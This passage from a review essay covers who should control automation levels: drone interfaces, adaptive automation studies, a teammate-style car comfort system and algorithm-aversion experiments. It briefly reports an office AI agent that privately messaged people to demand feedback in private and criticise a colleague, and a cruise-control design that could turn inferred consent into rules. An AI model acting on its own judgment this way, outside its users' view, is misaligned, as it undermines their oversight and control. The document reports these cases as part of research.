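Two years later, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the evidence for delegation preliminary and wrote that researchers still had to find out whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. The eight-robot result suggests that they might not. RoboFlag also compared operators who had more options with those who had fewer, and no machine changed the level of automation by itself. The experiments therefore support giving operators a choice instead of restricting them, but do not show that operators choose better than a machine would.

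### Four ways to control a drone

*Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) extended delegation to an interface with four control modes. The modes ranged from flying a drone with a stick and throttle to giving a command that started a play consisting of several automated tasks. The pilot could switch between modes at any time during a mission.

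*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the design's history at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Researchers interviewed drone operators about useful plays, then showed storyboards and a demonstration to nineteen operators, who found the idea promising. One intermediate mode was the "noodle", a flexible line that extended from the nose of the drone's symbol on the map. The operator bent it with the stick and throttle to draw the path the drone should fly next.

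Drawing a path usually took less than a minute. The researchers compared this with the paths' estimated flight times and concluded that the noodle could save 90% of the operator's attention. That figure seems optimistic because it leaves out any time spent checking that the drone is following the path and that the path is still a good one.

In the 2013 evaluation, pilots and video gamers used all four modes in a laptop simulation for 90 minutes, said aloud what they were thinking and filled in questionnaires. Both groups' comments were encouraging, but they also showed that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use. The comments and questionnaires are evidence about acceptance, but they cannot show whether people control drones better with four modes than with two, or whether they would choose the right mode when it mattered.

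More modes also give operators more chances to lose track of which one is active. Other experiments in the same programme looked at this indirectly. Participants assigned new photography tasks to several drones, then rerouted the drones to carry them out. Each job could have a low or high level of automation. People finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low.

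A follow-up with a heavier workload gave a similar result on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this result to mode confusion, and warn that raising the level of automation on one task to help an overloaded operator could do more harm than good if it adds to the confusion. The warning applies most obviously when a machine changes the level, but people also forget settings they chose themselves, as Degani did with his cruise control.

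### Levels that change by themselves

The same laboratory tested adaptive automation in its drone simulator. An algorithm tracked each participant's performance on five types of task. When performance fell, the algorithm raised the level of automation for one of these tasks, image analysis. When performance was good enough, it lowered the level to keep the participant involved.

Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks when the machine changed the level of automation than when the level was fixed. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their mental workload. However, they could not choose the level themselves, and might have liked that even more.

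The algorithm raised the level more often than it lowered it, apparently because performance at a high level was already good, which made the threshold for lowering the level hard to meet. This flaw tended to keep people at high levels, where they are more likely to become complacent. In the next experiment, the researchers made it easier for the level to fall. Participants still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and spent more time at lower levels.

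The benefit may have come from the changes of level themselves, if they made people pay attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by comparing changes triggered by performance with changes triggered by the clock. The two groups, with 24 participants in total, performed about equally well.

If that result holds, a machine doesn't need to monitor how the operator is doing, and a simple timetable would work as well and be easier to predict. But with 24 people divided between two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The group with performance-based changes also had significantly more of them, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended pairing participants, so that one member of each pair would get changes at the same moments the other's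 performance had triggered them.

Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, cite contrary research in which people hit more targets when help arrived in response to bodily signs of workload than when it arrived at random. The timing of help may matter more in some tasks than in others.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe another experiment, in which participants had four jobs. They identified targets from a drone's camera, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles, answered messages, and watched a map for symbols that changed. In one condition, the computer took over target identification at a set point in the mission. In another, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

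Both kinds of help reduced workload and led participants to notice more changes than they did with no help. Participants noticed the most changes, and were most aware of the enemy threat, when the help depended on their performance. That is slightly surprising, because the other kind was given whether they needed it or not. Perhaps participants who were coping stayed more alert by continuing to identify targets themselves.

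Professionals have shown a similar effect. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite a 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used a computer aid to plan aircraft descents. Pupil size and heart rate indicated lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic. Controllers can see for themselves how heavy traffic is, so the aid's behaviour probably didn't surprise them much.

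### The nuclear regulator's review

In 2020 O'Hara and Higgins reviewed this research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their review, *Adaptive automation*, has the same title as the driving experiment. They read the published literature, consulted automation experts and visited a company that was designing adaptive systems for nuclear plants.

The regulator had practical reasons to be interested. Labour accounts for more than half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, and the designers of small modular reactors hope to run them with fewer people. A smaller crew has more automation to supervise and less time to manage it.

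O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them, although fewer studies had examined this. Adaptive systems worked better when they followed etiquette like that of human crew members, which supports Miller's advice about interruptions.

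These findings support changing the level of automation over leaving it fixed. They are weaker evidence on who should change it, since an adaptive system can be better than a fixed one and still worse than a well-informed operator. O'Hara and Higgins also list the need for adaptive systems in actual operation as a research gap. RoboFlag was a game, and the Air Force experiments used a simulator, with no real drones at risk. A plant crew works with the same equipment for years, so it has time to learn how an adaptive system behaves or to grow tired of that behaviour.

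### When operators and machines each had the choice

Ruff and Calhoun directly compared two ways of setting the level of automation for the image task in the drone simulator. The algorithm set it according to performance on some trials, while participants could change it themselves at any time on others.

When participants set the level, they were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task but slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level keeps people alert but takes some of their time. They give no workload ratings for this comparison, so the only evidence from it that setting the level added work is the extra time participants spent on the images.

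They don't report which arrangement participants preferred either, but the more extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto the machine's recommendation. Less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which the machine waited for their consent. These are roughly levels 6 and 5 on Sheridan's scale. The wish for final authority may therefore vary with temperament, in which case a single fixed level would suit only some operators. But in a related experiment with twelve people, the links between personality and performance differed from task to task, so assigning levels by personality test would be unwise.

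A laboratory experiment with software menus is a clearer case of people preferring an arrangement that did not make them faster. The 27 participants used pull-down menus with four items in a separate part at the top. In one menu these items never changed, in another the users chose them, and in a third the software chose them based on what each person had used often and recently.

The fixed menu was significantly faster than the one the software adjusted. The menu that people adjusted themselves was also faster than the software's version, unless they tried it first, but it was not significantly faster than the fixed menu. Most people still preferred the menu they adjusted themselves. Choosing the items seems to have given them a sense of control, or a menu that looked right to them. However, using a menu rarely overloads anyone, so the experiment barely tested the main advantage of adaptive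 automation.

An Air Force experiment compared operator and machine control over a shorter period. Operators can easily lose their bearings when they switch from one drone's camera to another's. To help with this, a display zoomed out from the first camera to a view from about 12,000 feet, then zoomed in on the second drone's surroundings. In the automatic version, the high view lasted two seconds. In the semi-automatic version, operators could move the high view around and press a button when they were ready to zoom in.

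The results favoured letting operators control the high view. But operators who controlled it could also look at it for longer, and Ruff and Calhoun point out that a longer automatic view might work just as well. This confound is common in research on control because people who control something also tend to use it differently.

The most recent comparison is the 2025 experiment by Vogl and colleagues, in which voluntary handovers improved army aviators' trust and awareness. Of these comparisons, it best supports leaving the choice to operators.

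In these experiments, choosing the level of automation has a clearer advantage for operators' preference and trust than for their performance. Operators who set the level themselves work somewhat more slowly but are sometimes more aware of what is happening. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the job, since speed might matter more for an image analyst than for a pilot who has to stay aware because they may need to take over at any moment.

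### The case for letting the machine decide

To choose the right level of automation, an operator must judge correctly how well things are going. Zhou and Liao cite research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. The drivers in the Macquarie University study similarly overestimated their readiness to respond. An operator who doesn't realise they are missing things has no reason to ask for more help.

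Even an operator who realises it may not have time to act. Earl Wiener described automation as "clumsy" when it adds work at the busiest moments. For example, if a controller assigns a different runway during the last minutes of a descent, the crew may have to reprogramme the flight computer. An adaptable system can have the same fault, because deciding to hand over a task adds work when the operator is already busy.

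People may also choose differently under pressure than they said they would. In a 1972 observation that Bainbridge quotes, people overrode the computer more often when they were busy. In a recent competition, by contrast, many teams with an AI assistant had intended to work with it step by step but handed it whole tasks once time was short. Neither group seems to have adjusted the automation to suit the workload as advocates of adaptable automation expect.

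Too little work is also a problem. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, since attention slips when little is happening. A bored operator could take back some of the work, but may be too inattentive to think of it. A machine can return tasks on a schedule or whenever traffic is light.

Zhou and Liao apply this argument to people who watch building sites for hazards. An alarm set to catch everything produces so many false alarms that people begin to ignore it. Zhou and Liao propose an alarm that becomes more sensitive when the person seems unable to recognise the hazard in front of them. Such an alarm would help people who don't know they need help. To see whether a machine could detect this inability, they recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers who judged photographs of sites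 as safe or hazardous. But sorting recorded brain signals by how well people performed doesn't show that the alarm would make a site safer.

### Predictability, awareness and the trouble with sensors

A machine that sets the level of automation must estimate how well the operator is doing, and the estimate can be wrong. In a simulator, the software has a record of which symbols on the map changed and can count how many the participant noticed, but in real work there is often no such record. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that performance measures may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem, and that measuring performance may require another task.

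Bodily signals respond faster but have a different weakness, which Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow (2005) explain in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*. If sensors show that an operator is overloaded and the machine takes over a task, the operator's load falls and the sensors no longer show overload. A machine that relies on the sensors alone then gives the task back, even though the situation is as demanding as before and the operator may be unable to handle it. To avoid this, the machine also has to assess the situation, which is much harder than reading a heart rate.

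Even correct changes may cause problems if the operator does not expect them. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, argue that when a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from unpredictability may outweigh the benefit of automation. An operator who does not know which tasks the machine is doing may leave one undone or interfere with one already under way. Some operators, particularly those proud of their manual skill, may also refuse to accept a computer's decision about when they may use automation.

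Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo raise the argument from awareness but acknowledge that several simulation studies, including their own experiment with the map, found evidence against it. It is unclear whether the benefits found in those studies would carry over to real operations, because participants in an experiment usually know that the automation may change and have little else to think about.

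Predictability and accuracy seem to affect users of software interfaces differently. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied how easily users could foresee an interface's changes (predictability) and how often those changes were useful (accuracy). Users were much more satisfied when predictability and accuracy increased. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part more. A designer who relied only on satisfaction ratings could therefore make an interface more predictable and please its users without knowing whether they were working any better.

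### Asking before changing the level

Several designers have tried to combine the two approaches. Freedy and colleagues proposed an interface that would let operators plan a mission in as much or as little detail as they liked, while the system selected information and offered suggestions through a software assistant that operators could turn off. De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues describe a later interface of this kind for drones in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*.

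Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that operators set the conditions for automation before a mission, as in the helicopter associate. The machine could then respond quickly during the mission without surprising the operator, who would already have agreed to the rule. This lets operators choose when they are less busy, but it helps only in situations they foresaw.

For other changes, they advised designers to begin with systems that let the operator decide. The machine could ask permission to take over a task, or announce that it would do so unless the operator objected. They made an exception for emergencies, when the machine could protect the crew without asking.

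If the machine needs permission to help and the operator is too overloaded to answer, the help never comes. A machine that acts unless the operator objects will still help, but the operator may not know about it and may go on trying to do the same task.

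## A car comfort system designed as a teammate

In the designs described so far, the person is in charge of the machine. The pilot corrects the associate, and the drone operator calls the play. In *On human–machine relations*, Degani, Goldman and colleagues (2017) proposed instead that person and machine should be teammates, each with obligations to the other. They tried the idea on an electric car's heating and cooling system.

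Degani and colleagues start from research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people respond socially to computers and televisions, much as they do to other people. They infer that designers should study how people work together and build machines on that model. In *A team-oriented framework for human-automation interaction*, Goldman and Degani (2012) had already objected that designers mostly treat communication with automation as one-way. They argued that more capable machines make two-way cooperation possible and worthwhile.

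In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) made a related case against scales like Sheridan's, which rank a machine by its independence and neglect how person and machine depend on each other. For example, a computer at a low level may have more power than its level suggests if it has filtered the list of options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

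### Six attributes that bear on control

Degani and colleagues list eleven attributes of successful human teams. Six of them affect who controls what.

| Attribute | The person's part | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Agrees explicitly to work with the machine, or declines | Signals that it is available, or declines |
| Goals | States the real aim, such as being comfortable | Works towards that aim and makes its other aims known |
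| Planning | Takes the machine's plans into account | Takes the person's plans into account |
| Transparency | Supplies context and preferences | Shows its state, intentions and limits |
| Sensitivity | Stays aware of the machine's state and limits | Detects needs that the person has not put clearly |
| Responsibility | Looks after the machine | Follows programming to protect the person's well-being |

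The other five are common ground, beliefs, caring, trust and reflection.

Commitment works like a contract that either side can refuse. A driver might refuse because the machine seems unreliable. Degani and colleagues also imagine a future car that detects that its driver is unfit and either declines to take part or stops somewhere safe. The machine would then have final authority, at least over whether the journey continues.

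The framework does not specify who gives way when the two sides' plans conflict. Degani and colleagues write that they leave out authority, leadership and the distribution of power. Teams can have a leader, as an airline crew has a captain, so this is a large omission for operators who want to stay in charge.

### One driver in an overheated car

The car's ordinary controls let the driver set the temperature, choose one of six fan speeds and one of three modes, and decide where the air comes out and whether it is fresh or recirculated. They have traps like those Degani had found in autopilots. For instance, setting the fan to zero switches off the whole system, and the air conditioning sometimes starts by itself to cool the battery.

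To find out what a considerate teammate would do, Degani and colleagues had an expert sit in the passenger seat and work the comfort controls for eleven drivers, each on a drive of more than an hour. The drivers could tell him what they wanted in their own words.

On one drive the cabin started at 30°C with the fan at its highest speed. The driver said it was too hot, and the expert set 24°C and fan speed 3. She asked for cooler air, and he set 22°C and speed 4. Next she wanted the same temperature without the fan, so he kept the temperature, slowed the fan to 3 and sent the air to the floor. When she was hot again, he kept the temperature and fan speed but split the air between two levels. Finally she asked for the same temperature with no air on her hands. He lowered the temperature by one degree and raised the fan speed to 4, and she said that was fine.

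The last change was not what she had literally asked for. Degani and colleagues distinguish a driver's wants, which are the requests, from the needs behind them. They found that following every request literally could lead to a cycle of commands and complaints that never made the driver comfortable. The expert broke the cycle by recognising that the current approach was hopeless and starting again with a different configuration. Drivers relaxed as they came to trust him. They tolerated heat or cold for a while because they expected him to fix it, and they began to mention small discomforts they had at first kept to themselves.

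### Six buttons and a score

Degani and colleagues designed software to do the same job. The full design would use a profile of the driver to work out the need behind remarks such as "it's stifling here". The simpler prototype had six buttons: hotter, colder, stronger, softer, comfortable and uncomfortable.

The driver chose the direction of a change, and the software chose its size and the settings to produce it, including the air conditioning and where the air went. An expert had scored the possible settings in advance for how they would feel, and the software compared the scores of the last two settings used. Suppose these were 4 and 8 for airflow. If the driver asked for "stronger" again, the software treated the target as still far off and jumped to 16. If the driver asked for "softer", it treated 8 as too high and tried 6. When several settings had the same score, it picked the most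 economical.

A driver could correct the software by asking for the opposite direction. If repeated attempts failed, the driver could press "uncomfortable" to make it switch to a completely different configuration, as the expert had done. Degani and colleagues also considered a version that would need only complaints from the driver and another that would need no input at all, but the car lacked the sensors for either.

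With the six buttons, drivers could no longer choose individual settings such as fan speed 3. They were supposed to gain control of the result instead, much like a drone operator who gives a brief order.

### What the driving experiment found

Eighteen people then drove the same route in six stretches, two with the human expert, two with the software and two with the ordinary controls. Each stretch began with the cabin too hot or too cold and the fan at full speed. Drivers gave all their commands by voice, and the experimenter operated the controls.

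| Average | Human expert | Software | Ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests needed to become comfortable | 5.5 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| Frustration (1 to 10) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Overall experience (0 to 10) | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

Degani and colleagues describe the software as markedly better than a regular interface and almost as good as the expert. The software cut the number of requests by about half, which supports the first claim. The ratings support it less strongly. Drivers were not significantly less frustrated with the software than with the ordinary controls, and the difference in overall experience did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

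Workload was nearly the same with the software as with the ordinary controls, and significantly lower with the expert. The software may have had a benefit that went undetected because an administrative mistake left workload ratings from only twelve drivers. But saying a few more words may also take a driver very little effort, which would make the number of requests a poor measure of how much a system reduces workload.

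The ordinary controls also need separate commands for temperature, fan and air direction, while one press of "colder" can change all three. Any simpler panel would probably have reduced requests, whether or not it was sensitive to the driver's needs. To separate the effect of simplicity from that of sensitivity, the experiment would have needed a fourth arrangement with the same six buttons and fixed steps.

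Degani and colleagues did not ask drivers whether they felt in control, and they report no comments from drivers about trading control for convenience. The log they print for one driver contains remarks about heat and draughts. So the study shows that people could get comfortable with fewer commands, but not whether they minded giving up the settings.

The experiment also tested only half of the team idea. In the framework, the person also has obligations to the machine, such as attending to its limits, but the drivers only had to say how they felt.

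### From cabin air to cruise control

A comfort system is a low-risk place to test a machine that acts on needs instead of requests. The driver quickly notices a bad guess, can correct it, and is the best judge of their own comfort. By contrast, the airline crew whose autopilot kept climbing could not feel the mistake. A sudden jump to a different configuration that is harmless in a fan could be lethal in steering.

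Sensitivity might even make a safety-critical machine harder to predict. If it sometimes departs from the operator's request because it has inferred a different need, the operator has to work out whether an odd response comes from that inference or from a fault. With the expert in the car, the driver could ask for an explanation.

By then, Degani had already applied the team idea to cruise control, where the stakes are higher. In *Team-Oriented Human-Vehicle Interface For Adaptive Cruise Control System*, a General Motors patent application, Goldman-Shenhar, Degani and colleagues (2013) describe a system that prompts the driver to join a team and agree to a contract. They write that people have been slow to adopt car automation because they do not know how it works and are "not comfortable giving up control".

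The application's main safety example is an aircraft whose autopilot was correcting for ice on a wing. When the correction reached a preset limit, the autopilot returned control without warning, and the pilots did not know about the ice. Better communication would have helped, as the application argues. But a good subordinate would also have reported the ice, so the example supports two-way communication more than equality.

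The proposed cruise control can also include a selector that lets the driver set how much control the system has. This makes it adaptable automation, and the driver seems more like a supervisor than a peer.

Another feature could gradually take control away from the driver. If the driver agrees with the reasons for an action, the system can turn those reasons into a rule and apply it automatically in similar situations. The agreement may be explicit or inferred, so a driver who was too busy to object might unknowingly consent to a whole class of later actions. The application describes a design and reports no tests with drivers, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

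### Teammate, subordinate or tool

Goldman-Shenhar and colleagues complain that a person in a one-way relationship with a car treats it "as a subordinate" and disregards its physical limits and computing needs. In Miller's account of delegation, supervisors must know what their subordinates cannot do. This partly answers the complaint, because someone can respect a machine's limits without treating it as an equal.

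Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a machine is not an equal, while collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in how it reaches its goals, but people always set those goals, and their interests may differ from the user's. The car's air conditioning is a mild example, because its makers decided that it should protect the battery even when the driver wants something else. Calling it a teammate could hide that it also serves someone else's aims.

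In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to think of computers as tools, and mentions heating and air conditioning among the things people don't usually call teammates. He accepts Nass's finding that people respond socially to machines, but denies that this is a reason to make machines social. A design that doesn't imitate people might work better. One team had its rescue robot describe its camera images in text messages, when operators would have learned more, and faster, from the images themselves. Nass later wrote with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates", because people expect human behaviour from them and react badly when they don't get it.

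The driving experiment doesn't show which view is right. The human expert did best, which suggests that some of how people help each other is worth copying. But a panel of six buttons that hides the modes is also just a better tool, and Shneiderman could cite its success as support for his view. The views differ more in practice once the machine can refuse a request or make demands of its own.

### Who answers for the team

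The usual objection to machine teammates is that a machine cannot bear responsibility, because it cannot be sued, be punished or feel shame. Shneiderman argues that computers are never liable or accountable, and that this is why pilots of highly automated fighter jets still think of themselves as in control. Astronauts rejected early Mercury capsule designs that had no window, because they wanted to see out if they had to fly re-entry by hand.

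Degani and colleagues have a partial answer. They distinguish responsibility as an obligation to act, as accountability for one's actions, and as something a person gives or takes on. Designers can program a machine to meet an obligation, such as keeping the driver well. They treat caring similarly, following Kierkegaard in looking at actions rather than feelings, and accept that a machine cannot be benevolent. But they do not explain how a machine could be accountable after an accident. They observe that shame and the threat of retribution help hold people to their commitments, but offer no equivalent for machines.

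People seem to hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member is a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which a total of 1,801 participants considered a mistake made by a two-member bank lending team. In some versions, the mistake was discrimination against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants gave the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. This seemed to be because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

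These were judgements about imagined cases, and a court or an employer might judge a real one differently. If the pattern holds, people will not blame an automated teammate for decisions it shares with the operator. The designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reacted similarly to language models. They welcomed a brainstorming partner as long as the final judgement was clearly theirs, and they delayed, restricted or avoided using capable systems when they could not establish who would be responsible for errors.

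In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) looks for a middle position for medicine and war. Wood suggests that people at first treat autonomous systems whose workings they can't see somewhat like dogs, with themselves as the handlers. A dog has abilities of its own and is never wholly predictable, but its handler is responsible for what it does. Wood expects people eventually to see such systems as collaborators. The comparison makes it clear who is responsible, but it makes operators answerable for behaviour they can't fully foresee, which is what the pilots and drivers in Degani's earlier cases had trouble with.

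Teammate software has since reached offices, where it has made some of the demands that the comfort system never made. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a technology company where more than 20 teams had added an AI agent to their group chats and documents. When an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking that, as a team member, it be given such feedback in private. The lead was impressed, but a user on another team was "freaked" out when the agent privately criticised the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke.

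The people interviewed disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a user elsewhere insisted that teammates are human. Others called it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice", and many expected it to earn autonomy step by step. It was also unclear whose orders the agent should follow, a question of authority that Degani and colleagues had left out. One user compared it to an intern with nine people giving it instructions.

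## Forecasters who may adjust an algorithm, and what people pay for control

Nobody asked the drivers with the six-button comfort system whether a say in the result was enough control, but psychologists and economists have used simpler tasks to study how much control people need. They let people decide for themselves or leave the decision to an algorithm or another person, and paid them according to the results. Poor choices cost participants money, so their choices are better evidence of what they wanted than questionnaire answers.

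### Predicting test scores with an imperfect model

Statistical models forecast many things more accurately than people do, but people often refuse to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Most people who had not seen the model perform were willing to use it.

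The follow-up study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants read nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students and predicted each student's percentile in a standardised maths test. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

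Before starting, most participants had to commit to using either their own forecasts or the model's for all 20 students. In the first experiment, which 288 people completed in a university laboratory, participants could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. In the second, which 816 people completed online, they could earn up to 50 cents.

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
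|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Change all of them freely | Not asked to choose | Not tested |

People who could not adjust the model's forecasts made larger errors and earned smaller bonuses than the other groups because fewer of them chose to use the model. They were no worse at forecasting themselves.

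The group with complete freedom received the model's forecasts and used them as they wished, so the experiment does not show how many people would accept the model if they could adjust its forecasts freely. They changed the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average and made smaller errors than the people who could not change them. Seeing the model's forecast first seems to have kept them from guessing wildly.

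### Why the size of the adjustment matters

About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. If people wanted control in order to correct the model's mistakes, the larger limit should have attracted more of them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more control. Those who chose the model did not use all the control they had, changing its forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when the limit was 2.

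If people accept a system almost as readily when they can barely influence it, their acceptance is a poor measure of whether they have enough control to stop it from doing something dangerous. Likewise, the helicopter pilots' acceptance of an assistant they could correct doesn't show that they had enough control over it.

The evidence that people don't care how much control they get is weaker than the evidence that they want some. With about 200 people in each group, the 3-point difference between the limits of 2 and 10 percentiles has a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 points. The real difference could therefore be 10 points, though that is still much smaller than the 21-point jump from no control to the smallest amount. Each participant also saw only one limit, and 2 percentiles may not seem small to someone who doesn't know that others have 10. People who saw both limits might well have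 cared about the difference.

People also wanted control over forecasts made by humans. In another experiment, with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others a previous participant's forecasts, which had the same average error. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who accepted them rose from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the person. So people were reluctant to commit to imperfect forecasts from either source, and more reluctant when the forecaster was human. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol also failed to reproduce the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice.

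### What adjusting does to accuracy

In a third experiment, 818 online participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and they were about equally satisfied whether their adjustments were limited or unlimited.

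But people who adjusted the model's forecasts freely made them significantly worse, while those who adjusted them within the limit made no significant difference. The average bonus was 19 cents for the unchanged model and 18 cents for free adjustment.

Participants then saw their average error and chose a method for the second round. Each could choose the unchanged model, their own forecasts or one kind of adjustment.

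| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with free changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

These errors partly reflect who chose each method, but they help show why letting people adjust the model can reduce the overall error even if their changes make its forecasts worse. Suppose that 47% of people accept the unchanged model, as in the second experiment, and the rest rely on themselves. The average error is then 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5 percentiles. If permission to adjust raises acceptance to 71%, the average falls to 20.0 before anyone changes a forecast. Adjustments would cancel this gain if they made the model's forecasts 2.1 percentiles worse. Free adjustment made them about 2 percentiles worse, so nearly all of the gain would disappear.

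People who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to give up control in the second, when 30% of them chose the unchanged model, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it. They may have come to trust the model by working with it. However, those who had been forced to use the model had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not learned how inaccurate their own forecasts were.

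### Replications

Several teams have repeated the basic comparison with other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 157 German students to forecast the price of an invented share. When the students could not influence an algorithm, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% when they could change each forecast by up to €5, or about 5% of the average price.

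A third group could influence the algorithm only beforehand, by choosing how much weight it gave to market sentiment. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, not significantly more than among students who had no influence over it. Gubaydullina and colleagues concluded that people want the final say over the result. But they had told the students that sentiment mattered less than the other factors, so the students may have seen little value in choosing its weight.

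Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, found mixed results on two online platforms. Letting people choose which kind of algorithm to train made them more willing to use it, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people control over both the process and the result worked no better than giving them control over just one. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later account of this work, reports that the findings only partly confirmed the benefit of control over results and that the study had problems with reproducibility.

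*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), the most recent replication, found the effect again. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Of those who had to choose, 51% accepted the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% did when they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the weather, the time and other facts. The graphs made little difference, as 64% of those who saw them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The army aviators in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues likewise gained more trust from control than from information. However, the bicycle forecasters saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they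 would have needed nearly 1,300 people to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy.

People who could adjust the model's predictions freely did fairly well in this experiment. Their average error was 100 bicycles, compared with 110 for people whose adjustments were limited and 128 for people who could change nothing. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. As in the earlier work, people with complete freedom saw every prediction and could not choose to work without the model. The model's own average error was about 80, so many of them would have done better to leave its predictions unchanged. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions, so the right to make changes was useful in itself for some people.

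### Betting on oneself

These experiments show that people will give up accuracy to keep some control over the forecast, but they don't show whether people know they are doing so. Someone who wrongly believes that their own forecasts are better than the algorithm's may have no particular desire for control. To distinguish this mistake from a desire for control, researchers have to find out what people believe about their chances before looking at what they choose.

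Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, did this with a quiz. An earlier version of the paper (2012) describes the design. Participants looked at each quiz question for 15 seconds, then estimated their chance of answering their own questions correctly and an anonymous partner's chance of answering a different set correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner correctly answered a question from the other set.

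A participant who gives herself a 40% chance and the partner a 46% chance expects $8.00 from betting on herself and $9.20 from betting on the partner. If she still bets on herself, she gives up $1.20 by her own estimates. Overconfidence cannot explain this choice, because the 40% already includes any overconfidence.

In the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the decisions. Given what they believed, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had only wanted to maximise their money. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

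People differed widely around that average. In the 2012 analysis, 69 participants made choices consistent with a set price for control. By the stricter of two methods, 45 of them would pay nothing, 18 would pay to keep control and 6 would pay to avoid it. The 18 would give up about $3 of expected earnings on a $20 bet. The wish for control may therefore be strong in a minority and weak or absent in most people.

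Participants might also have bet on themselves because they knew little about the partner. Owens and colleagues gave some of them the partner's score on a practice quiz, the difficulty of the question and the partner's own estimate. This information did not reduce the average amount individuals would pay for control. However, the pooled choices in that group showed almost no preference for control, partly because a few people repeatedly bet on the partner at a cost to themselves.

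### Paying to choose between random shapes

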